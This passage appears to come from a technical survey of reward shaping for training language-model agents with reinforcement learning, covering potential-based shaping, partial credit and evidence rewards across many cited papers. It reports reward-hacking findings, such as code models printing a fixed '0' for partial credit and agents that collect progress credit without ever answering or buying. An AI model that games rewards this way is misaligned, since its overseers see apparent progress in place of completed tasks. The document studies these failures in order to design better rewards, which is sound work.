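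Garg and colleagues propose setting the baseline to the group's average or a fixed correctness threshold, whichever is higher. If the threshold is 1, an almost-solved attempt always gets −0.2 and a failure always gets −1, so the update never directly reinforces an unsuccessful attempt. They tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a language model, to rate proposed solutions to mathematics or coding problems. Models trained on one subject with this baseline did better on the other subject than models trained with ordinary GRPO. This is evidence of better generalisation, but the experiment did not involve agents that had to finish a long task.

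A new baseline alone may also not be enough to remove the attraction, because subtracting the same number from every reward does not change the average direction of the update, as long as the algorithm does not also rescale the rewards group by group. When training makes failures less likely, the other outcomes become more likely. In the example, "almost solved" gains about ten times as much probability as "solved" because it starts out ten times as likely. Any benefit would have to come from the size and noise of individual updates, and Garg and colleagues do argue that their baseline helps by making updates more cautious.

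Ranking failed attempts is not always harmful. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained language models of three sizes on AppWorld, where an agent carries out a user's requests in simulated apps. A program then runs a list of checks, and an attempt succeeds only if it passes them all. One variant of GRPO added up to 0.5 to each attempt's score, in proportion to the share of checks it passed. The three models were tested on two sets of tasks, giving six comparisons with plain GRPO. Models trained with the variant finished more tasks in four comparisons and fewer in two. Every difference was under 2 percentage points, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

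In that experiment, applying partial credit to the whole attempt neither caused a plateau nor clearly helped. The theory would predict little stalling there because the untrained models already finished between 11% and 37% of the test tasks, whereas the investigator in the three-outcome example starts at 1%.

### Credit for code that runs

Partial credit often goes to something even easier than collecting evidence, such as using the right format. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B on cryptography puzzles, with a tool for running Python code. The model earned 1.0 for the right answer, 0.1 for giving its answer in the required format, 0.2 for a valid tool call and 0.5 for code that ran without an error. A correct attempt could therefore earn up to 1.8, compared with at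 most 0.8 for an incorrect one.

In initial experiments with harder puzzles, the models converged early on the easy rewards and did not pursue the answers. Muzsai and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of right answers, though they give no figures for these runs. They then trained only on easy puzzles, which the model initially got right about 10% of the time. At that rate, 57% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success, compared with 8% at a rate of 1%. The rates of correct formatting and working code rose mostly in the first 30 to 50 updates, while the share of right answers rose gradually to about 30% over roughly 250 updates. The researchers also added penalties for invented outputs and answers, so the easier puzzles may not account for all of the improvement.

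A much smaller credit can also do harm. *Agnostics* (2025) describes a way to train language models to write code in many programming languages. The standard reward was 1 for a program that passed every test. In a side experiment with Lua, the researchers added a reward of 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but gave the wrong output. Two models trained this way solved 13.3% and 15.6% of held-out problems, while the model trained without the extra reward solved 24.8%. During training, the reward from partial credit rose faster than the reward from correct programs. The models often wrote what they called a draft, a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0".

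A correct program earned five times as much as one that printed "0", but on a problem the model is unlikely to solve, printing "0" may be its best choice rather than a stall. The fixed string always earns 0.2, while a serious attempt earns nothing if the program crashes. The string has the higher expected reward when a crash is more than four times as likely as a correct program. The same reward can therefore favour finishing on easy problems and stopping short on hard ones.

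## Shaping rewards that cancel over an episode

In the last two sections, the agent kept its partial credit whether or not it finished the task. A designer can instead take back that credit by the end of the episode, usually with potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999.

### The formula and why it cancels

A state, s, is the agent's situation at one moment, including everything that affects what can happen next. The designer gives each state a potential, Φ(s), a number that should rise as the agent gets closer to finishing. A move from state s to state s′ then earns a shaping reward of

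F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task's own reward, where γ is the discount factor.

Randløv and Alstrøm's first bicycle agent had no penalty for losing progress. They report that it rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point (not around the goal, as some later accounts say). A simpler version would be a straight track where every move has a reward of −1 and every move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. One move forward and one move back earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent gains by going back and forth forever. Suppose the bonus is instead the change in potential between positions, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the track. With no discount, the move back loses the 3 that the move forward earned, and the two moves total −2, the same as without shaping.

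The same thing happens over any path. Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁ and so on up to sₙ. With no discount, the shaping rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain. This is a telescoping sum. With a discount, the reward for the move from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ counts γᵗ times, so it adds γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ) to the return. The next move subtracts γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁), which is why the formula needs a γ in front of Φ(s′). The total is now

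γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the episode never ends and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change where it starts, so the shaping moves the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy is still the best. (Rewards for each gain in how well the evidence so far supports an answer can telescope in the same way.)

Ng and colleagues prove this for each separate decision. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. It equals the expected value of the immediate reward, R, plus γ times the highest Q available in the next state, s′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives the same equation with R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as the reward and Q − Φ in place of Q. Each action in s is therefore worth Q(s, a) − Φ(s) under the shaped reward. Because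 Φ(s) is the same for every action, their order does not change.

A similar calculation works for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal too. Ng and colleagues also show that, without more knowledge of the environment, a designer can get this guarantee only from a shaping reward of this form.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem is about which policies are best and does not guarantee that training will find them. A potential that rises with every irrelevant record the investigator reads satisfies the theorem just as well as one that tracks the evidence.

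A good potential makes the best action easy to recognise. If Φ(s) were exactly the best return available from s, the best action in every state would have a shaped value of zero and every other action a negative one, so an agent would need to look only one step ahead. The designer does not know those returns, so Ng and colleagues suggest estimating them. In one test, their agent had to collect four flags in order before going to a goal, and the potential estimated the remaining return from the number of flags already collected. Laud and DeJong (2003) study learning speed in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, and analyse how shaping focuses exploration on the states that matter most.

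With GRPO, shaping rewards that fully cancel add no learning signal. Suppose all eight attempts at a case start from the same brief, and the potential Φ is zero at the end of each. Shaping then changes every attempt's total reward by the same constant, −Φ(s₀), which disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's average, so a group with no successes still has no effect on the policy.

Some algorithms score each action by the rewards that come after it. In these algorithms, shaping changes the score by −Φ(s), which is the same for every action in that state and so works like a baseline. It can make updates less noisy, but their average direction is the same as with the completion reward alone. Full cancellation therefore removes the incentive to almost solve a case, but it also removes the help that partial credit gives when successes are rare. Methods that learn an estimate of each state's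 value and update it at every step have more to gain, since they can use a rise in potential before later steps cancel it.

### The potential at the end of an episode

In practice episodes end, so the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not shrink to zero. If the agent can finish in different states, its actions affect that term and the guarantee fails. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. One action leads to a goal with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other leads to a goal with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent starts from a potential of 0, so the two actions earn 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. It prefers the goal with zero reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10.

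Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero at whatever state an episode ends in. The shaping reward on the last move then cancels any gains or losses from earlier changes in potential. In earlier work Grześ had suggested giving no shaping reward on the last move, but that does not help, because the states just before the two goals can also have different potentials, and that difference would remain in the agent's total reward.

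The rule also applies when a step limit cuts an episode off, because the state where that happens counts as an ending. If another episode passes through the same state and continues, the state keeps its usual potential in that episode.

A designer could easily apply the rule to answers and forget to apply it at the step limit. Suppose a case has four key records, Φ is the share of them the investigator has read, and rewards are not discounted. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With one turn left, the investigator has read three records, so Φ is 0.75, and it would answer correctly with probability 0.7. If the program resets the potential to zero when it processes an answer but not when the episode ends at the step limit, the investigator loses 0.75 in shaping reward by answering and nothing by timing out.

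| Which endings set the potential to zero | Expected return if it answers | Return if it runs out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Answering only | 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.7 = 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.75 + 0.7 = 1.45 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.7 = 0.70 | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 |

In the first row, timing out earns 0.05 more than answering. The investigator earns more by answering only if its chance of being right is higher than Φ, so the more evidence it has, the more certain it needs to be. Once it has read all four records, even an answer that is certain to be right earns only as much as timing out. That mistake produces a plateau when the task is almost solved, because the reward favours timing out over answering.

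Answering is also the better choice here under the second row, but the leftover potential can distort other decisions. Suppose the investigator has a spare turn, and the fourth record is so confusing that reading it would lower the chance of a right answer to 0.5. Reading it and then answering would still raise the expected return, from 1.45 to 1.5. With zero potential at both endings, the same choice lowers the expected return from 0.7 to 0.5.

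### Taking the bonus back only after a success

Under Grześ's rule, an attempt that fails after finding all the evidence ends with the same total as one that found nothing. Mirchandani and colleagues therefore apply the rule only to successful episodes in ELLA, their method for agents that follow instructions in a grid world. ELLA subtracts the bonuses at the last step of those episodes but lets the agent keep them after a failure.

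Because later rewards count for less, the subtraction has to be larger than the original bonus. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 earned twenty steps before the end requires a subtraction of about 0.122. A successful episode then has the same return as it would without bonuses, so the agent gains nothing from completing extra subtasks before succeeding.

Mirchandani and colleagues note that subtracting the bonuses from every episode would have preserved the optimal policies. They decided against it because every failed episode would then have returned zero, which might have slowed the agent's learning. Most episodes fail early in training, so the subtraction would have cancelled most of the guidance then.

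To keep failure from paying better than success, they limit the bonus, λ, to

λ < γᴴr / K,

where H is the step limit, r is the reward for succeeding on the last possible step, and K is the number of simple instructions that could earn a bonus. One of their tasks has 128 steps and 36 such instructions, and a success on the last step earns 2 out of a possible 20. If the discount factor were 0.99, λ would have to be below about 0.015. The researchers warn that smaller bonuses may help less, and they suggest loosening the limit when the designer knows how quickly a good agent finishes or how few subtasks an episode really contains.

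In the time-limit example, this rule also makes answering the better choice. The investigator gets a total of 1 if it is right and keeps its 0.75 if it is wrong, so its expected return from answering is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925, compared with the 0.75 it still gets if it runs out of time.

But the limit only ensures that a failed episode earns less than a certain success. Suppose one line of inquiry solves the case 30% of the time and earns no bonuses otherwise, while another always turns up three key records and never solves it. The first has an expected return of 0.3 and the second earns 0.75, so the investigator maximizes its expected return by choosing the line that never solves the case. The guarantee is safer in a grid world, where a good agent can complete nearly every task, than in an investigation. ELLA also gives some failed attempts higher returns than others, so partial credit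 can draw a policy towards almost solving a task. The experiments did not include a version that took the bonuses back from every episode, so they do not show how much it helped to let failed episodes keep them.

### Progress that an agent can lose

A count of records read can only go up, but in many tasks a mistake can undo earlier work or make later work useless. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, DARS, whose potential falls after such a mistake.

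DARS breaks a task into conditions, called predicates, and records which ones are prerequisites for others. If a shopper wants a lotion of a certain size and scent below a certain price, the size and scent depend on having the right product, but the price limit does not. After an attempt, a language model marks the steps where the agent established, broke or repaired each predicate. A fixed formula, rather than the language model, then scores each predicate. An established predicate scores 1 if all its prerequisites are sound, and e^(−λd) if the nearest broken one is d links away, where λ is a decay rate, usually 1. Broken and unestablished predicates score 0. The potential is the average of these scores, and each step's reward is the change in potential.

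If the agent switches from lotion to body wash, it loses the credit for the product, keeps about 37% of the credit for size and scent, and keeps all of the credit for price. When it returns to the lotion, it gets the lost credit back. The credit for a step can therefore be positive or negative.

An earlier test shows that training can go wrong when credit has only one sign. Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating an object and putting it away. They based the potential on milestones in the simulator and compared signed credit with two one-sided versions.

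- With credit for progress only, the number of steps that earned positive credit rose from 8.6 to 17.3 per episode between the early and late halves of training, while success fell from 17% to 14%.
- With penalties only, success stayed near 3% and the potential remained low.
- With signed credit, training "avoided both collapses", according to the appendix, which gives no success rate for this version.

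The progress-only result looks like the bicycle problem, since the agent collected twice as much credit but finished slightly fewer tasks, but the appendix does not describe how it earned the extra credit. Without a success rate for the signed version, the test is better evidence against the one-sided rewards than it is of how much signed credit helps, if at all.

The group also tried a simpler reward that found the first mistake in a failed attempt and gave credit to the steps before it. This raised success on ALFWorld by 3.2 points. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it lowered the average task score (which gives marks for meeting some requirements) by 42 points, because the agent could earn credit for sensible browsing without buying anything. On questions that required a search engine, success fell to 0%, and the agent gave no answer in 96% of attempts.

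### How clipping and unfinished endings weaken the guarantee

The usual version of DARS limits the reward for each step to between −0.3 and +0.3 so that it does not overwhelm the completion reward. This clipping breaks the telescoping sum. For example, an agent that has established all three predicates in a chain might break the first one, repair it, and then establish it again.

| Step | Potential afterwards | Change | Reward after clipping |
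|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the first predicate | 0.17 | −0.83 | −0.30 |
| Repairs it | 0.67 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| Establishes it again | 1.00 | +0.33 | +0.30 |
| Total | | 0 | +0.30 |

The agent is back where it started but has earned 0.3. Large losses are especially likely to exceed the limit, while the agent can recover in several smaller steps and receive most of the credit for each.

Chen and colleagues checked 57,600 ALFWorld attempts for this kind of cycle. They found one in 1.2% to 1.5% of attempts, with no upward trend during training, and on average clipping removed slightly more credit than it added, so the agents did not seem to be exploiting the clipping. Clipping could still hurt in other ways. On WebShop, the small model completed 63.0% of purchases with clipping and 67.7% without it, compared with 65.9% for the baseline method. The group compared these settings on the same 256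 tasks it used for its reported results, which may somewhat overstate the better setting's advantage.

Even without clipping, the undiscounted shaping rewards add up to the potential at the end of the episode, not zero. DARS penalizes the agent for losing progress but does not generally remove the reward for progress it still has when time runs out. Chen and colleagues do not claim that DARS preserves the optimal policies, and some designers of progress scores for long tasks give up that guarantee on purpose. The remaining reward may also be part of what makes the method useful. DARS mostly runs on top of GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts. If the potential depended only on the state and cancelled completely, those comparisons would remove its effect.

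The WebShop version partly closes the gap. Its instructions tell the language model to mark the chosen options and attributes as lost if the episode ends without a purchase. But if the agent meets every requirement before it buys, the potential is already at its maximum, so the purchase earns no shaping reward and only the completion reward encourages it.

On search questions, the potential has one predicate for each fact the agent must find and one for a supported answer. If a question needs two facts, an agent that finds both but never answers keeps two-thirds of the potential. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this shaping reward and the usual completion reward. From update 330 on, the model made three searches on every validation question and got none right.

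They attribute this to the credit that an agent can keep without answering. Yet a supported answer would have raised the potential further, and an unsupported one would have left it unchanged, so not answering did not earn a higher total. The collapse may therefore have been due more to a failure in training than to a reward that made stopping short the best choice, although discounting and the scaling within groups make it hard to be sure.

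The remedy was a separate reward for committing to an answer. It added 0.5 when the agent first gave a supported answer, subtracted 0.8 if it never gave one, and subtracted 0.3 for an unsupported answer. The 0.8 penalty is larger than the two-thirds that the agent could keep by finding two facts and never answering, so it has some of the same effect as setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode. These are the results on 350 held-out questions, each from the version that scored best on a separate validation set.

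| Training reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Completion reward only (GiGPO) | 39.5% |
| With the commitment reward | 24.6% |
| With the graph potential | 36.9% |
| With both | 41.6% |

With the commitment reward alone, the model learned to answer without searching. The 36.9% comes from update 80, well before the potential-only run collapsed. Halving the step rewards cut the combination's score to 39.7%, almost the same as the baseline.

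### Where the signed potential helped

The largest gain was on ALFWorld, where the small model reached 96.9% success after 500 updates, compared with 86.9% for GiGPO. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98.6%, but GiGPO's 98.1% left little room for improvement. Each figure comes from a single training run, so luck could account for part of the gap.

On WebShop, DARS raised the average task score from 85.7% to 87.9% when Chen and colleagues trained the larger model from its original weights. This score gives partial credit for meeting some of the requirements. The share of fully correct purchases did not increase. It was 76.2% with DARS and 77.3% with GiGPO, a difference within the noise.

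In another experiment, they continued training models that had already learned the task. The larger model's success rose from 84.0% to 88.3% with DARS, but an equal amount of extra GiGPO training brought it to 86.8%, so the shaping accounted for only about a third of the gain. For the smaller model, the extra training accounted for the whole gain. In a separate experiment, they trained the smaller model from its original weights. DARS was 5 points ahead of GiGPO at update 150, but the two were level by update 200.

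The links between predicates seem to matter. When Chen and colleagues gave full credit to work that depended on an unrepaired mistake, success on ALFWorld fell from 92.0% to 86.0% in a 200-update run. In a separate comparison, removing all of that credit gave 84.2% success, while decaying it as usual gave 91.4% and decaying it more gently gave 94.3%. On WebShop, replacing the real prerequisites with a chain in the order of the agent's actions lowered success from 63.2% to 49.0%, because a mistake then reduced the credit for later, unrelated work.

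The potential is also only as accurate as the language model's reading of the attempt. Six reviewers examined 54 difficult annotations from ALFWorld and found 34 correct, 12 with a minor error and 8 with a major one. Some of the major errors gave a failed attempt too much credit, the kind of error most likely to encourage an agent to stop before finishing the task.

### Bonuses that depend on the agent's history

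So far the potential has depended on the agent's progress within one attempt. Some useful bonuses also depend on what the agent saw in earlier attempts. In random network distillation, for instance, the agent earns more for reaching unfamiliar states, so the same state earns less as training goes on. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests ways of keeping such bonuses from changing the optimal policy.

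One earlier method adds up all the bonuses and subtracts them at the end of the episode. The agent trained this way never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge, a long video game with very few rewards, because of discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a bonus from the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a final penalty about 23,000 times as large. ELLA's subtraction grows in the same way, but its episodes are short enough to keep the penalty manageable.

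Subtracting each bonus one step later avoids the explosion, but an agent trained this way still did worse than one trained with the unmodified bonus. Another method gradually reduced the bonus to zero by the middle of training. Performance was good at first, dropped as the bonus neared zero, and did not recover. All these methods preserve the optimal policies in theory, but none helped the agent find a better policy than it found with the unmodified bonus.

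The new method, ADOPS, adjusts the bonuses instead of making them cancel. It trains one critic, or estimator, to predict the task's own future rewards and another to predict future bonuses. For each action, it compares the two predictions with the average for the current policy. If an action is worse than average on the task's own reward but the bonus would make it look at least average, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action looks just below average. If an action is at least average on the task's own reward but the bonuses would make it look worse, ADOPS raises its bonus. Otherwise it leaves the bonus unchanged.

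Suppose another request is worth 0.3 less than the investigator's average choice on the completion reward, but has a bonus advantage of 0.5 because the record is unfamiliar. Together these favour the request by 0.2, so ADOPS subtracts slightly more than 0.2. If the bonus advantage were only 0.2, the request would already be 0.1 worse than average, and ADOPS would subtract nothing. The total bonus can therefore depend on what the agent does, which a fully cancelling reward does not allow. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Ng and colleagues, which assumes a designer without knowledge of the particular environment, because ADOPS uses estimates of what each action is worth there.

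The proof assumes exact values, but the experiments had to use learned estimates. It also assumes a training algorithm that does not settle on a policy when changing one action would clearly improve it. On Montezuma's Revenge, three versions of ADOPS, with 20 runs each, scored higher than the methods that cancel or fade out the bonus, though some of those methods had only one or ten runs. The best version, which introduced the corrections gradually as the critics improved, also beat the ordinary bonus by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038).

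When an agent is stuck on an almost-solved plateau, the critics are the part of ADOPS most likely to fail. If the investigator has almost never named the right cause, the first critic has few successes from which to learn the value of answering, and it may rate another request just as highly. ADOPS would then not reduce the bonus for making another request. GRPO does not train a critic, so a designer who uses it would have to add both critics.

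## Scoring evidence and crediting the step that found it

So far, we have measured the investigator's progress by counting the key records it has read. A designer could instead measure how probable the right answer has become, or how well the investigator would answer if it had to stop now. The designer also has to decide whether finding evidence should make the investigator more likely to repeat the whole attempt, or only the request that found the evidence.

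### Why evidence is worth anything

Reading a record does not solve the case, so its value has to come from what the agent does afterwards. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, make this precise by treating learning as a decision problem over the agent's knowledge. A state in this problem has two parts, the physical situation, s, and the history, h, of everything the agent has observed. V*(s, h) is the highest return an agent can expect from that state, including the benefit of anything it might still learn. It splits into two values:

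V*(s, h) = V*(s, h₀) + [V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)],

where h₀ is the history before the agent has learned anything. The first term is the value of opportunity, or what the physical situation is worth on prior knowledge alone. The term in brackets is the value of information.

Suppose a crash has two equally likely causes, and an investigator with one turn left earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected reward is 0.5 without evidence and 1 if it has already read a record that settles the cause, so the information is worth 0.5. A record about the crew's uniforms is worth nothing, and so is the decisive record if the investigator has no turns left to answer. V* assumes that the agent makes the best possible use of what it knows, so a real investigator that misreads the record gains less than 0.5 from it.

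Bonuses mislead an agent when they do not track these values. For instance, an agent rewarded for unpredictable observations may keep watching a television that changes channels at random, even though what it sees is never useful.

Lidayan and colleagues prove that if a bonus is the change in a potential φ that depends on the whole history h, γφ(h′) − φ(h), the algorithm that learns best with the bonus also learns best without it. No other form of bonus guarantees this for every problem.

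The other result is about the policy that training produces. It requires a potential that has an upper limit and never falls during training. For any margin ε, after some point in training, the policy that earns the most with the bonus is within ε of the best policy for the real task. This is because the potential must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on no policy can gain much from further increases.

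One test of this used a simple problem with 100 levers, one of which gave a reward. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried. Agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents without a bonus and still settled on the rewarded lever. Agents with a bonus for varying their recent choices kept switching between that lever and others.

Another test used Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. When the agent earned a reward at each step for its distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal, because reaching the goal ended the episode and stopped the rewards. An ordinary potential based on the current distance prevented this but did not help the agent learn. A potential based on the greatest distance so far in training, with some smoothing, got the agent to the goal sooner.

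Evidence rewards for search agents usually fail the second condition because they reset with every question. An investigator that earns a reward for finding five key records in one case can earn it again for five more in the next, so the incentive never fades. A reward based on the number of distinct records it has read across all of training would meet the condition, but would run out once it had read them all.

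### Counting the facts an agent has found

The most direct measure is coverage, the share of the required facts that the agent has found. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EG-GRPO*, reward each fact the first time it appears in the agent's search results. If a question needs K facts, the reward on turn t is

(number of required facts first found on turn t) / K.

Scoring evidence this way requires a list of facts for every training question. Developers often create such questions automatically by following a chain of facts from one subject to another, then keep only the question and answer. Luo and colleagues also keep the facts. After each attempt, a judge model compares the list with numbered extracts from the search results and finds the earliest extract that supports each fact.

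One of their questions asks which journal published a writer's research on African literature. It identifies the research through a concert tour that visited Africa and ended the same year a film about a US president came out. The list for this question has seven facts. If the agent's second turn reveals when the tour ended and when the film came out, that turn earns 2/7, or about 0.29. Finding the same facts again earns nothing, and the total for an attempt cannot exceed 1.

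But all seven facts have the same weight, and four of them concern only the tour and the film, so an agent could earn 0.57 without looking for the journal. It could also earn credit for a fact that it never noticed in its search results. An agent that found the answer by a route the question's designers had not recorded might earn very little.

Luo and colleagues compared coverage in correct and incorrect attempts at 320 training questions, with eight attempts at each. The median coverage was 42% in correct attempts and 26% in incorrect ones. Correct attempts tended to find more evidence, but half of them found no more than 42% of the facts.

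EG-GRPO gives this credit to individual turns. Each turn's score is the evidence the agent finds on that turn and later, with later evidence discounted by 5% per turn. The method compares this score with those of other turns on the same question, preferably turns where the agent had already found the same facts. If there are too few of these, it uses turns where the agent had found the same number of facts, and failing that, all turns on the question. It multiplies the result by a weight, w, and adds it to the attempt's usual GRPO advantage. A missing or malformed answer also adds a penalty of 1 on the last turn, but the update excludes attempts that time out.

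They trained two Qwen3 models on 2,316 questions with access to the live web, then tested them on five sets of difficult search questions: BrowseComp, its Chinese version, GAIA and two editions of xBench-DeepSearch. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 32.3% correct, compared with 27.3% when trained using GRPO with the completion reward alone. The 30-billion-parameter model averaged 34.3%, compared with 30.6%. Without GAIA, the smaller model's average gain falls from 5.0 points to 3.4.

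The weight on evidence mattered. These are averages for the smaller model on the same five benchmarks.

| Weight on evidence, w | Average correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27.3% |
| 0.25 | 30.7% |
| 0.5 | 32.3% |
| 0.75 | 30.5% |
| 1.0 | 29.7% |

Luo and colleagues suggest that too much emphasis on finding evidence can interfere with putting an answer together, but even the largest weight did better than none. Matching turns by what the agent already knew seems to matter less. The average was still 31.6% when they compared each turn with all others on the same question.

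### Measuring the rise in the probability of the right answer

A designer who has the right answers but no lists of facts can ask how much each turn changes the probability that a language model gives to the right answer. Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, use this as the reward for a turn:

α × [log p(right answer after the turn) − log p(right answer before it)],

where α sets the size of the reward. If a question has several acceptable answers, p is their combined probability. It comes from a "teacher", a frozen copy of the model in training that they replace with a newer copy every 200 updates.

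Suppose the teacher gives the right cause of an accident a probability of 1% at the start, 20% after the first record and 60% after the second. With α = 0.1, the first record earns 0.30 and the second earns 0.11. The reward depends on the logarithm of the ratio between successive probabilities, so the first record's twentyfold increase earns more than the second's threefold increase, even though the second is larger in percentage points.

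Xie and colleagues set the potential to zero at the end, which makes the reward potential-based. The potential before the last turn is the logarithm of 0.6, or −0.51, so that turn adds 0.05 and brings the total to 0.46. An investigator that answers right after the first record gets 0.16 on its last turn, and its total is also 0.46. An investigator therefore can't get more of this reward by collecting more evidence instead of answering.

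This makes it less obvious why the reward should help. TIPS uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a critic to predict the rewards that follow each action. With the settings in these experiments, the shaping acts only as a baseline, and a perfect critic would remove its effect. Any improvement must therefore come from less noisy updates or from the effect on an imperfect critic. That would fit the training curves, where accuracy drifted down late with the completion reward alone but stayed steady with TIPS.

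The models were trained on two sets of questions, NQ and HotpotQA, and tested on seven. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers that exactly matched an accepted answer rose from 37.3% with ordinary PPO to 41.7% with TIPS. Its F1 score, which gives credit for words shared with the right answer, rose from 45.1% to 51.2%. It improved most on questions that require several linked facts. For the 3-billion-parameter version, exact matches rose from 30.2% to 33.6%. Scoring the turns added about 12% to the computation.

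The choice of teacher was critical. Training Qwen2.5-7B with a smaller but more accurate teacher reduced exact matches to 30.0%, well below ordinary PPO. A record that makes the answer clear to one model may not help another much. Keeping the starting model as the teacher throughout was worse than updating the teacher during training, but still better than PPO.

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, use a similar reward to teach models the game Twenty Questions. The model tries to identify a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. After each reply, the method measures the probability, b, that the model gives to the secret word. The evidence reward for turn t is

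λ × max(log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁, 0),

so a fall in probability costs nothing. There is also a reward of 2 for winning and penalties for taking extra turns, repeating questions and asking invalid ones.

The 4-billion-parameter model won 33.7% of its test games, compared with 24.4% when GRPO scored each game as a whole. The 1.7-billion-parameter model won 24.8%, compared with 16.5%. Both asked fewer questions and stopped repeating themselves sooner in training. The larger model also did better on tasks it had not trained on, including a murder mystery with five suspects, where its success rate was 28.5 points higher than the GRPO model's. However, the new method both added the evidence reward and computed a separate advantage for each turn, so these results do not show how much each change contributed.

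Ignoring falls means the rewards no longer cancel. If the probability goes from 10% to 40%, back to 10% and up to 40% again, the agent earns the reward for the same rise twice. With λ = 0.1, the detour adds 0.14 to the reward, and the penalty for its two extra turns subtracts 0.10. But the method credits each turn only for its own change in probability, so the question that caused the fall gains nothing from the recovery, which makes it hard for the agent to learn such a loop.

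Auzina and colleagues ignored falls in log-probability because counting them made training unstable. The changes ranged from about −22 to +24, so a single bad turn could outweigh a win. Training also collapsed when λ was 0.5 or more. Xie and colleagues got the opposite result. TIPS scored 40.9% on exact matches when it kept falls and 35.2% when it discarded them, compared with 37.3% for ordinary PPO. They think the falls carried useful information about bad turns.

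The probability of the right answer can also rise without new evidence. In TIPS, the teacher reads the agent's reasoning and queries as well as the search results, so a lucky guess in a query could raise the probability just by adding the answer to the text the teacher reads. The final cancellation in TIPS keeps the guess from changing the total for the attempt, but the turn with the guess may still get credit for finding evidence.

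### Testing whether the agent could answer now

A high probability for the right answer does not guarantee that the model would give it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, therefore have the model write an answer after each search, using only what it has found so far, and score that answer against the right one. If qₜ is the score after search t, the search earns

α × (qₜ − qₜ₋₁).

One question asks for the birthday of the director of the film *The Opposite of Sex*. The correct answer is April 14, 1955. Before searching, the model guesses April 20, 1962, which gets one word in three right and has an F1 score of 0.333. The first search identifies the director, and the test answer becomes April 14, 1950, which scores 0.667. The second search finds the date of birth and raises the score to 1. Each search raises the score by about 0.33, so with α = 0.5, the usual setting, each earns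 about 0.17.

Over T searches, these rewards telescope to α(q_T − q₀), so the agent can't gain by forgetting something and finding it again. But the total still includes the final test score, q_T, so an agent that starts at 0 and reaches a perfect test score keeps 0.5 even if its real answer is wrong or missing. A right answer brings the total to 1.5, so the reward does not favour stopping short, though it ranks some failed attempts above others. Zhang and colleagues describe the reward as redistributing the final outcome among the searches, but that holds only if the test answer and the real answer score about the same.

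An agent's test answers can differ a lot from its final answer. In one case, the agent had to say how the White House's East Sitting Hall was first used. It found a page saying the hall was a reception room, and its final answer was correct. But its test answers were all wrong, so the search that found the page earned no reward. The last test answer was "2,161,000", a number from an example in the agent's prompt.

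Zhang and colleagues address this by also training the model on the test answers, rewarding each one for its score. This seems essential. The table gives average F1 scores for versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of multi-step questions.

| Evidence reward | Training on test answers | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 48.4 |
| None | Yes | 48.4 |
| Scored with the current model's answers | No | 47.5 |
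| Scored with a frozen GPT-4o's answers | No | 48.1 |
| Scored with the current model's answers | Yes | 50.3 |

Without the extra training, the evidence reward did slightly worse than no evidence reward, even with a much stronger model writing the test answers. With it, the score was about 2 points higher. (The paper reports two different scores for the full method on one of the three sets, and the lower one would reduce that lead to 1.4 points.)

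OASES averaged an F1 of 50.0 on five question sets, compared with 42.1 for Search-R1, an earlier agent that learned from final answers alone. Most of that difference probably doesn't come from evidence rewards, because Zhang and colleagues' own model without an evidence reward was already about 8 points ahead of Search-R1 on the three sets in the table. They also tested TIPS, which averaged 38.8, below Search-R1, so the gains that Xie and colleagues found with TIPS over ordinary PPO may depend on the training setup.

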